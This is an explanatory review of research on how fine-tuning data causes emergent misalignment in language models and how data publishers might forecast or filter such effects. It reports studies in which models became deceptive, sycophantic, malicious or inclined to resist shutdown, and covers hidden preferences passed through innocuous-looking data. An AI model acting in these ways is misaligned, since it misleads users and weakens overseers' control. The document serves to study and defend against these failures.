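In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They used either the highest-voted answer to each question or the most down-voted one. Both datasets made the models broadly misaligned. The down-voted answers had a larger effect, though the researchers don't say how much larger. Since highly rated answers also caused misalignment, false statements are unlikely to be the whole cause.

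Wang and colleagues found much weaker effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on real vulnerable code from public repositories, poor answers to maths questions, and questions that were broken or violated OpenAI's content policy, as well as on good data of each kind. Some models gave malicious answers, but mostly when they had also begun to write nonsense. Once the researchers left out models that were too often incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset, and bad data led to only slightly more misalignment than good data, and not consistently.

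Even the malicious answers were milder. A model trained on ordinary Python functions told someone with a trespassing neighbour to urinate on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance". Models trained on human answers that GPT-4o had lightly reworded were more coherent and less misaligned. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on text unlike the model's own writing disrupts the model. The same could be true of the chemistry answers, but this is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues used different models and scoring.

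Harmless human-written data can also make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), fine-tuning three open models on Dolly, a published collection of ordinary instructions and answers, substantially raised their harmfulness scores, to between 0.20 and 0.30 out of 1. This differs from emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful responses to harmless requests.

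### The same data in different models

A publisher who knew that a dataset had misaligned one model still couldn't assume that it would misalign another. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known or suspected to cause emergent misalignment. They tested every model for eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 items, leaving out items on the subject of the training data. For each kind of misbehaviour, they calculated

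shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

If a model deceived users in 20% of answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift would be 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always misbehaves. The table gives the average over all 13 datasets.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
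| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B have similar averages, but the same data made Qwen3-8B much more sycophantic and barely changed Gemma-3-4B's sycophancy. Gemma-4-31B looks fairly safe on average, but it became considerably more deceptive. Models trained on good answers to the same questions hardly changed, so the content of the answers mattered.

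Some of the differences may have other causes. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its apparent misalignment could be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method may have reached too little of it to have much effect. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues got their rate of over 60% from Qwen3.6-27B, so the Qwen family does not appear to be immune. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once.

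Repeating these experiments matters because chance can determine whether a model becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code with two random seeds each. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times, and three others did so once. This kind of data often has little effect on smaller models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of nine open models in which insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers only from 0.07% to 0.68%. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried a dataset of numbers that other researchers had designed to cause misalignment, but it did not do so in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Size can't fully explain these results, however, because Domingues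 and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility.

The effects may be more regular than these results suggest. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared how strongly models misbehaved on the subject they were trained on and on other subjects. The relationship between the two was nearly the same in Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Models may therefore differ partly in how thoroughly they learn the narrow misbehaviour. But a publisher doesn't know how thoroughly an unknown model will learn it, and the relationship changed when the researchers fine-tuned different layers of the model.

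### Bad characters and lost safety training

The best-supported explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues used software that separates a model's internal activity into millions of features, and looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona", responds most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour.

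The idea is that a malicious character would plausibly give bad advice about cars, so training can easily produce such advice by making the whole model more like that character. But the character would also give bad advice on other subjects, such as robbing banks. This fits the finding that training on insecure code did little harm when the code was presented as teaching material, since a teacher has an innocent reason to write it. It also fits Graham and colleagues' observation that showing GPT-4.1 five of their training examples in a prompt, without training it on them, shifted its answers in the same direction, though less far. The model must therefore have already had the associations.

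On this account, a publisher should ask whether each item is acceptable and also what sort of person would have written the data. The second question might have raised suspicions about unexplained security flaws. It is less helpful for country music, because the publisher would have to guess which political views an unknown model associates with it.

Alternatively, fine-tuning may weaken earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that behaved better at the start deteriorated more. The Dolly result also suggests this, since nothing in that dataset points to a malicious author. The models still seem able to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a detector built to recognise harmful requests from a model's internal activity still worked after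 fine-tuning on harmless data, even though the model refused less often.

Lost safety training cannot explain every case. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and training on wrong advice made it about as misaligned as the normal version. Both explanations may be right about different datasets. Where safety training is wearing off, screening every item would not help a publisher, because nothing is wrong with the items. The developer would have to test whether the finished model still refuses harmful requests. Forecasts may be possible in other cases, and *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports some that perform well above chance without running the model in question.

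### From small experiments to published datasets

In nearly all these experiments, researchers fine-tuned a model on between 50 and 26,000 examples, and they had usually constructed the data so that most examples shared a flaw or slant. The results are most relevant to publishers of small fine-tuning datasets, especially AI-written ones, and much less relevant to publishers of web archives. If each example had a few hundred tokens, 6,000 examples would be less than a millionth of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, and none of these experiments tested the effect of such a small share in pretraining.

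Diluting bad fine-tuning data with good data helps, but it is hard to say how much is enough. In datasets of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues saw misalignment when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, while insecure code had a mild effect when it made up 75% of the data. They warn that these shares are not safe limits. The toxic persona was already more active at 5%, where their tests detected no misbehaviour, and other researchers have altered models' behaviour with much smaller shares of malicious data.

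Developers can prevent or reverse much of the damage if they notice it. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping early often avoided the problem. Wang and colleagues returned their misaligned GPT-4o almost to normal by training it on fewer than 200 examples of secure code. But according to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, earlier experiments showed that diluting the data or adding harmless training can merely hide the misbehaviour. The model then passes general tests but still misbehaves when a prompt resembles its original training data. A developer who doesn't know what was in that data may never try such a prompt.

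## Can unsafe behaviour be forecast from the data when the model is unknown?

The surest way to find out whether a dataset makes a model unsafe is to fine-tune the model on it and test the result. A publisher can't do that with models it doesn't know about. In 2026, several research groups tried to predict the result from the data instead, either by having an AI model read the dataset or by measuring a model's internal response to it. They designed these methods mainly for developers, who know which model they will train. A publisher would have to use them without knowing the model.

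### Asking about models, datasets and failures

*Alignment Forecasting*, from September 2026, is the most direct test. It contains more than 5,000 forecasting questions, each about whether fine-tuning one model on one dataset would clearly increase one failure mode, meaning a kind of misbehaviour such as deception or sycophancy. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, but not every combination, because fine-tuning every model on every dataset would have been expensive.

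Ten of the datasets consist of AI-written answers with a single flaw. In the finance dataset, for instance, the assistant makes confident predictions without mentioning uncertainty, and in the journalism dataset it claims to have done research it never did. The researchers kept only answers that an AI safety monitor did not flag, so a publisher could easily have released such data in good faith. Six other datasets contain checked, harmless answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The remaining 16 come from two published collections of chat data, Dolci and UltraChat, and the researchers mixed flawed examples into most of them, usually at 10%, 25% or 50% of the total.

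To find out what really happened after fine-tuning, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode. In one, a user says that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a bold and smart move, and one of the four possible replies enthusiastically agrees. Each model answered every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times afterwards. An increase in bad answers counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than

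threshold = *m* + *K* × *s*,

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six harmless datasets caused in the same model. The researchers chose the multiplier *K* for each model so that harmless data would cross the threshold at most 5% of the time. This matters because almost any fine-tuning shifts a model's answers a little.

### Four signals and a formula

The forecaster combines four signals, all of which are available before anyone fine-tunes the model in question.

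| Signal | How the researchers obtained it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often this failure appeared when they fine-tuned other models on other datasets | +0.96 |
| Targeted corruption | One AI model samples 100–200 of the examples and writes a short report, and a second scores how coherently the data pushes towards this failure | −0.50 |
| Broad corruption | The dataset's highest targeted-corruption score for any failure | +2.40 |
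| Starting tendency | How often the model picks the bad answers before fine-tuning | −0.19 |

A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability *p*:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = −1.97 + the sum of each signal times its weight,

with each signal measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, the forecast is 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.97), or about 12%. If both corruption scores are one standard deviation above average, it rises to about 48%. If only the model's starting tendency is one standard deviation above average, it falls to about 10%.

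Broad corruption has the largest weight because flawed data tends to cause several failures at once, as in emergent misalignment. Targeted corruption has a negative weight because the two corruption scores nearly always rise and fall together, so one corrects for the other in the formula. Leaving out targeted corruption did not make the forecasts worse.

### How good the forecasts were

The researchers fitted the formula to results from the 12 weaker models, then tested it on the five strongest, using nine datasets they had also held out. The failure appeared in 95 of the 426 test cases, or about 22%.

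Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher forecast to a random case in which the failure appeared than to a random case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The test set contains 95 × 331 = 31,445 pairs of one case with the failure and one without, and the four-signal forecaster ranked about 25,000 of them correctly.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
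|---|---|
| Models forecasting their own behaviour | 0.45 |
| Frontier models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on forecasting questions | 0.68 |
| Frontier models shown how weaker models turned out after training on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| Four signals and logistic regression | 0.801 |

The researchers also tested yes-or-no forecasts on a version of the test set in which half the cases showed the failure. The four-signal forecaster was right 69.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, asked directly, were right 48.8% and 51.0% of the time, no better than chance.

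When frontier models were given results from weaker models, most of their improvement came from the first weaker model on the list. A publisher could therefore learn a good deal about larger models by fine-tuning one small model on its data.

Prompted models did much better in another experiment. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but cause at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or talking as if it were the nineteenth century. They showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which behaviour each would cause. Most datasets caused several, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The 21 researchers whose answers counted were right in 63% of trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86%.

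GPT-5.6 Sol's 86% was partly luck. When it did not name the behaviour that the search had aimed for, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets happened to cause. If only the intended behaviour counts, it was right 57% of the time and the people were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

This is still far better than its coin-toss result in *Alignment Forecasting*, probably because the task was easier. The participants knew that every dataset had some effect and only had to pick it from a list. A publisher doesn't know whether its data has any effect at all, and judging whether data changes a model enough to matter seems to be harder than recognising the kind of change. Even with the list, all three of the AI models that Ye and colleagues used as auditors missed the intended behaviour for 20% of the full collection. That figure doesn't apply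 to ordinary data, since the search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to spot.

### What an alarm would mean

Suppose a publisher uses a forecaster that flags 70% of real failures (its sensitivity) and does not flag 70% of the cases without a failure (its specificity). The measured figure, 69.7%, is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so this example assumes that the two are equal and rounds them to 70%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 cases, each a combination of model, dataset and failure mode.

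| | Failures in 22% of cases | Failures in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 154 of 220 | 14 of 20 |
| False alarms | 234 of 780 | 294 of 980 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 40% | 4.5% |
| Failures among cases without an alarm | 11% | 0.9% |

Nobody knows how often published datasets cause such failures, but the rate is probably below 22%, because the researchers deliberately put flawed data into most of their datasets. If the rate were 2%, a publisher that acted on every alarm would respond to 21 false alarms for each true one.

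A stricter alarm with the same average of sensitivity and specificity, such as 50% and 90%, would help somewhat. At the 2% failure rate, about 9% of its alarms would be true, but the publisher would miss half the failures. In either case, an alarm would be a good reason to fine-tune a test model, but not to withdraw a dataset. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence of safety, since it only lowers the probability of failure from 2% to about 1%.

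### How much depends on the model

*Alignment Forecasting* also estimates how much each factor matters. The researchers coded each outcome for the 12 weaker models as 1 if the failure appeared and 0 if it didn't. They then measured how much of the variance in these outcomes the failure mode explained, how much more the dataset explained, and how much more the model explained after that.

| Source of variation | Share |
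|---|---|
| Failure mode | 0.08 |
| Dataset | 0.33 |
| Model | 0.19 |
| Remainder, including how particular models react to particular datasets | 0.40 |

Someone who knows the data but not the model can therefore account for at most about 0.08 + 0.33 = 0.41 of the variance. The researchers calculated each share from group averages of the same outcomes they were trying to explain, so each share is an upper limit, and a forecaster facing new data would do worse. The remainder of 0.40 includes measurement noise, so the part that depends on the pairing of model and dataset is probably smaller.

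The forecaster performed well below the ceiling. Its mean squared error on the test set was 0.134. A forecaster that gave every case the same 22% probability would have had an error of about 0.173, so the four signals reduced the error by a little under a quarter.

Other results from the same study suggest that not knowing the model is less of a handicap than these shares imply. Only one of the four signals, the starting tendency, gives any information about the model. Removing it lowered AUROC only from 0.797 to 0.782 in a version of the forecaster fitted for this comparison. The forecasts also held for five models stronger than any used in the fitting. The researchers conclude that the forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, with a small correction for the model. A publisher could therefore make forecasts without information about the model and lose little accuracy.

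Both sets of results can be true because the model makes a large difference, but its starting tendency is a poor measure of that difference. Nobody has found a much better measure that works before training. A developer who uses this forecaster can therefore hardly predict unsafe behaviour better than a publisher can, until the developer trains the model and can test it.

The forecaster is also better at judging how dangerous a dataset is than at predicting what will go wrong. Reading the data raised AUROC from 0.70 to 0.79 among cases with the same failure mode, but made no difference among cases with the same dataset, because knowing which failures are generally common was just as useful. A publisher might therefore learn that its finance dataset is risky, but not whether to warn about deception or sycophancy.

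Ye and colleagues provide further evidence that effects carry over between models. They found their datasets by fine-tuning a single Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, then trained five other Qwen and Llama models on each one. Of these datasets, 72% increased the intended behaviour in all five models. Only 53% did so among the datasets whose effects every AI auditor had missed, so the effects that are hardest to foresee also carry over less consistently.

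The 72% figure may be too optimistic, because it includes any statistically significant increase. Domingues and colleagues compared the size of the effects and found that the same data changed some models many times more than others. Ye and colleagues tested only small models, with at most 14 billion weights, and some datasets lost their effect when the researchers repeated the training. A publisher may therefore be able to predict the direction in which its data will change many models, but be much less confident about the size of the change.

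### Imitating the effect of training

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how training data would affect a model when a reader could see no sign of the effect in the data. They call this task Data2Behavior. One dataset contained lists of numbers generated by a model with a preference for pandas, as in the subliminal learning experiments. Others contained ordinary questions and answers from which the researchers had removed every visible sign of a preference for Ronald Reagan, New York City or the UK.

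The method needs a copy of the model before fine-tuning. The model reads each training example, and the researchers record its internal activity at the last token, which is a long list of numbers for each layer of the model. They average these lists over all *n* examples:

*h* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ) ÷ *n*.

Then they ask the model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and add the average to its normal activity *a* while it answers:

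new activity = *a* + *k* × *h*.

The scaling factor *k* sets the strength of the intervention. If the examples share a faint trace of fondness for pandas, the average should preserve it, and a large enough *k* should amplify it until it changes the answer. The researchers ask variants of the question many times and use the share of answers that mention pandas to forecast what fine-tuning would do. For Qwen3-14B, this took about 18% of the computing time of fine-tuning in the panda test and about 27% in the New York test.

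The researchers compared the method with two kinds of screening that a publisher might try first. One searched the data for suspicious words, and the other asked GPT-4o to look for hidden signals. Both failed, scoring 0% on all four preferences. GPT-4o failed even though they had told it that traits can pass through seemingly unrelated data and had listed signs to look for.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. Each number is the share of answers that named the favoured thing.

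| Hidden preference | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but was far too low. A publisher would have expected a mild preference, but the model named Reagan nearly every time. The New York forecast was wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data without the hidden preference lowered the New York score even further, to 0.8%, so something about the fine-tuning itself probably caused the fall. Adding an average to the model's activity doesn't reproduce that effect.

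The good forecasts are also less impressive than they look, because Wang, Xu and colleagues tried scaling factors between 0 and 8 and chose one after seeing the results. The choice made a big difference when they forecast how often the model would give unsafe answers after training on harmless instructions. The forecast was 46.9% with a factor of 1, 52.1% with a factor of 2 and 1.1% with a factor of 3. They reported 52.1%, and the true figure was 44.85%. In an appendix, they describe their rule as taking the largest factor at which the model still writes coherently. A publisher could follow this rule without fine-tuning anything, but here it gave a worse forecast than a factor of 1.

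Data2Behavior may still be useful to a publisher of AI-written data who knows which model wrote it, since subliminal learning works best when the later model is built from that same model. The publisher could run the test on that model if its weights are public, but would have to think of the right question. Someone who never asks about presidents won't find the preference for Reagan. The experiments also used only datasets made up entirely of biased examples. The researchers expect a mixture of biased and normal data to be harder, but have not tested one.

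### Screening with persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 to monitor and control a model's character, can be used to score individual training examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts with a plain-language description of a trait, such as "dishonest". The persona vector is the difference between the model's average internal activity when it displays the trait and when it doesn't. A training example's score is how far it moves the model's activity along that vector compared with what the model would normally produce. This can flag examples that AI content filters miss.

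*DataShield* (2026) applies a similar idea to harmless instruction data, scoring examples with a vector for compliance. In two open models, training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples sharply increased the share of attacks that got the model to answer harmful requests, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples preserved its safety. A publisher could use a popular open model to do the same sorting before releasing a dataset. Running every example in a large dataset through a model takes a lot of computation, so *DataShield* uses a shortcut to reduce the work.

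Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether persona vectors can also predict how much damage a dataset will do, with disappointing results. They scored their datasets of wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports on eight traits. Within each subject, answers that were more badly wrong generally scored higher for dishonesty. But each subject had a different starting level, and across all four the dishonesty score was almost unrelated to how misaligned the trained models became, with a correlation of 0.05. The Machiavellianism score was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.78, but a publisher would have had to know beforehand which trait to trust.

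They also made two versions of the data for each of 12 false facts. One came from a model told to assert the false fact, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which the fact was true. The first version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, yet both versions had similar scores on all eight traits. The vectors could detect that something in the data was false, but not which version would do more harm. Like the questions in Data2Behavior, the vectors only cover traits that someone has thought of in advance.

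A method that doesn't require a list of traits has produced more encouraging results. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. They broke down a Llama model's internal activity into many small features, grouped related features, and counted which groups were more common in the preferred answers. They predicted that training would strengthen those groups. Across the whole dataset, these predictions explained 90% of the variation in how the groups changed after training. For particular kinds of request, they explained 58%, partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

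The dataset was the preference part of Dolci, which the Allen Institute for AI had already published. Bhalla and colleagues found that many of its preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and as expected, the model scored worse on a safety test after training on it. This is the clearest case of a screening method finding a real problem in a published dataset, and the publisher could in principle have found it first. However, the 90% applies to one known model, with software built for that model, and doesn't show how well the predictions would hold for others.

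### Filtering UltraChat

A forecast would be more useful to a publisher if it also identified which examples to remove. *Alignment Forecasting* tested this on 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had passed OpenAI's moderation. In each round, a system forecast which failures the data would cause, and an AI classifier used the forecast to find and remove conversations that displayed any of them. The process stopped when no forecast was higher than it would be for harmless data, after removing 244 conversations.

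The researchers then fine-tuned models on the remaining 756 conversations, on all 1,000, and on the 1,000 with 244 removed at random. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to the share of bad answers on the multiple-choice questions, averaged over 15 failure modes.

| Model | All 1,000 | Filtered | 244 removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
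| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

Filtering clearly helped Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model. For GPT-4.1, removing conversations at random worked better than filtering, and the researchers have not tested an explanation for this. For every model except Qwen3.5-4B, the improvement over using all the data was less than half a percentage point, which the researchers consider too small to affect behaviour.

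They also had GPT-5.5 hold 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1 and rate how concerning its behaviour was on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 before any fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between the last two is well within the margin of error. In shorter conversations of up to ten turns, the model trained on filtered data was rated slightly more concerning than the one trained on all the data.

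The result may be weak partly because training on UltraChat alone hardly worsened the models' behaviour, so there was little to fix. When the researchers replaced 10% of the data with sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the increase in bad answers by 26% in one model and 59% in another, though they measured this only with the multiple-choice questions. Forecast-guided filtering may therefore be worthwhile for a publisher who has reason to suspect a problem. There is no good evidence yet that it improves the behaviour of models trained on a collection that already looks clean.

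### What the publisher doesn't know

Nearly all these tests involved a known model, which the researchers fine-tuned on a dataset they could read in full, with settings they had chosen. A publisher can partly make up for not knowing the model. The four-signal forecaster works almost as well without information about the model. For methods that use a model's internal activity, the publisher can substitute several popular open models, but not closed models such as GPT-4.1, whose internal activity isn't accessible.

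Not knowing the rest of the training data is harder to make up for. As the share of sycophantic examples in UltraChat rose from 0 to 50%, the forecaster in *Alignment Forecasting* stayed about equally accurate, but it could sample from the whole mixture each time. A publisher sees only its own data. If a developer combines that data with ten other datasets, the publisher can't tell whether they will dilute a flaw in it or make the flaw worse.

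The publisher also does not control the training method. The forecaster has only been tested on fine-tuning with 1,000 examples, not on pretraining or on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Even the choice of which weights to train can make a large difference, as Feng and colleagues showed in an experiment with a preference for cats.

Later training can also weaken an effect without removing it. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI. Adding more documents in which AI systems behave well reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. This effect shrank but persisted after the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The publisher of such documents could have foreseen the direction of the effect, but not how much of it would remain after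 a particular developer's later training.

Knowing the model, the data and the training method doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. Anthropic knew all three when it trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills. According to Ye and colleagues, the dataset made the model more dishonest, and this was discovered only after release. A publisher can't reasonably promise more than the developer could have. It can, however, fine-tune a few named open models on its data and publish the settings and results for each. Developers could then check whether their own model and method are similar enough for the results to apply.

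## What does removing harmful material before release achieve?

Forecast-guided filtering made little difference to models trained on data that already looked clean. Most filtering aims only to remove material that someone can recognise as harmful, such as pornography, racist abuse or technical information about weapons. A publisher can do this without forecasting how any model will behave. Whether it makes later models safer depends on the kind of material removed and what developers do afterwards.

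### How filters work on billions of documents

Publishers can't read billions of web pages, so they start with simple tests. Some check only a page's address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a large collection of web text filtered this way, using a list of 4.6 million blocked domains and a score for suspicious words in each address. Other tests discard every document that contains a word on a blocklist. These tests ignore context, so a list that includes "sex" removes health advice along with pornography.

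If someone has already identified a file as illegal, a program can compute a short fingerprint of it and look for files in a dataset with the same fingerprint. This method seldom removes the wrong file, but it can't find illegal material that no one has identified yet.

A classifier can judge documents that no list covers. It learns from labelled examples to score each document, and the publisher removes those above a chosen threshold. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Asking Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about each document worked best on test documents, but was too expensive for a whole pretraining corpus. A much smaller fine-tuned model did almost as well. Yet when the researchers added Sonnet as a second step after the small model,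 the filtering slightly increased the trained model's dangerous knowledge. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the AI-written documents used to test the classifiers. A publisher therefore can't rely on a classifier's test score alone.

Every filter misses some harmful documents and removes some harmless ones. Suppose a publisher has 1 million documents, of which 1,000 are harmful. A lenient filter finds 70% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A strict filter finds 95% of the harmful documents but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The publisher could also run the strict filter first and have a better classifier check only the flagged documents. Suppose that classifier labels 90% of the harmful documents it checks as harmful, along with 2% of the harmless ones.

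| | Lenient filter | Strict filter | Strict filter, then second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents removed | 700 | 950 | 855 |
| Harmful documents missed | 300 | 50 | 145 |
| Harmless documents removed | 999 | 49,950 | 999 |
| Share of removed documents that are harmful | 41% | 1.9% | 46% |

Harmful documents are so rare here that about 98% of what the strict filter removes is harmless. The second check recovers most of those harmless documents and still misses fewer harmful ones than the lenient filter. It is also practical, because the better classifier reads only 50,900 documents.

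How much harmless material a publisher should accept losing depends on the harm. Losing 50,000 harmless pages may be acceptable to remove weapons information, but probably not to remove swear words.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked best against specialised knowledge. Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on the same number of filtered examples. They then asked multiple-choice questions about dangerous science, on which guessing would score 25%. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

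(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

The filtered model did not get significantly worse at prose, code, mathematics or ordinary chemistry and biology. But Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized, and it knew little about the dangerous subjects in the first place, so there was little to remove.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and tried to prevent them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They removed the 8.42% of documents in the main pretraining data that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. For the last 50 billion tokens, they compared two filters. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding a classifier to check the flagged documents reduced this to 4.96%.

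The researchers tested the models on a public set of questions about biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models still did somewhat better than chance on the remaining multiple-choice questions, but no better than chance when they had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their overall performance on subjects other than biology did not fall.

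Further training on Wikipedia text also did not bring back the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid a safeguard added to another model after pretraining.

Evo 2 is a model that predicts and generates DNA sequences rather than text. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. According to ScienceBlog, the model performs poorly on these viruses, and no better than chance on certain tasks. NVIDIA, which helped to develop the model, reports that it remains useful for ordinary work such as predicting the effects of mutations.

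Arc Institute announced in *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* that the team would release the training data as well as the model. The institute is therefore also a data publisher, and anyone who trains a model on its dataset alone also trains it without the excluded viruses. The viruses were probably easier to exclude than dangerous web pages would be, because a published genome normally comes with the name of its organism.

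Later training or supplied documents can restore some of the knowledge that a filter removed, so filtering lowers the risk without ending it.

More recent experiments suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. These are too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the researchers removed medical knowledge instead. Removing medical documents left the largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computing power. Removing only the medical words and phrases, from all documents, left it about as good as one trained with less than 1/7,000, though it also became slightly worse at biology. Document filters miss medical passages in articles about other subjects and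 discard harmless passages in medical articles.

Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer lowers its threshold and uses enough computing power in pretraining. The lower threshold removes more harmless text, as the strict filter above did.

These results may not hold for truly dangerous knowledge in the largest models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unanswered the related question of whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that a filter has approved.

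### Whose text the filters remove

Filters for offensive language have a worse record. The best-known case is C4, a corpus that researchers made from the April 2019 copy of Common Crawl. They removed every document that contained a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", a list compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what the list had removed. The list had cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. In a sample of the removed documents, only 31% were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. In a sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and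 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

They also used a statistical model to estimate which variety of English each document was in.

| Variety of English | Share of documents removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of the documents. The estimates are rough because the statistical model used to identify varieties of English was trained on tweets, but the differences are large. A word that is an insult from a stranger may be friendly within a group, and a blocklist can't distinguish the two uses. Dodge and colleagues warn that models trained on data filtered this way will work poorly on text by and about minorities, and they recommend against using blocklists on web text. A publisher that filters out hate speech to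 protect a group can therefore cause a different kind of discrimination against it.

Newer filters remove less text but can still affect some groups more than others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to samples from the August 2024 copy of Common Crawl and counted the mentions of named people that each removed. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A classifier used for a later corpus, Dolma, removed 0.9% and 0.3%. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, removed nearly equal shares, 0.13% and 0.11%. Some of the difference may be justified, since the Western women whose mentions the filters removed most often were pornographic actors.

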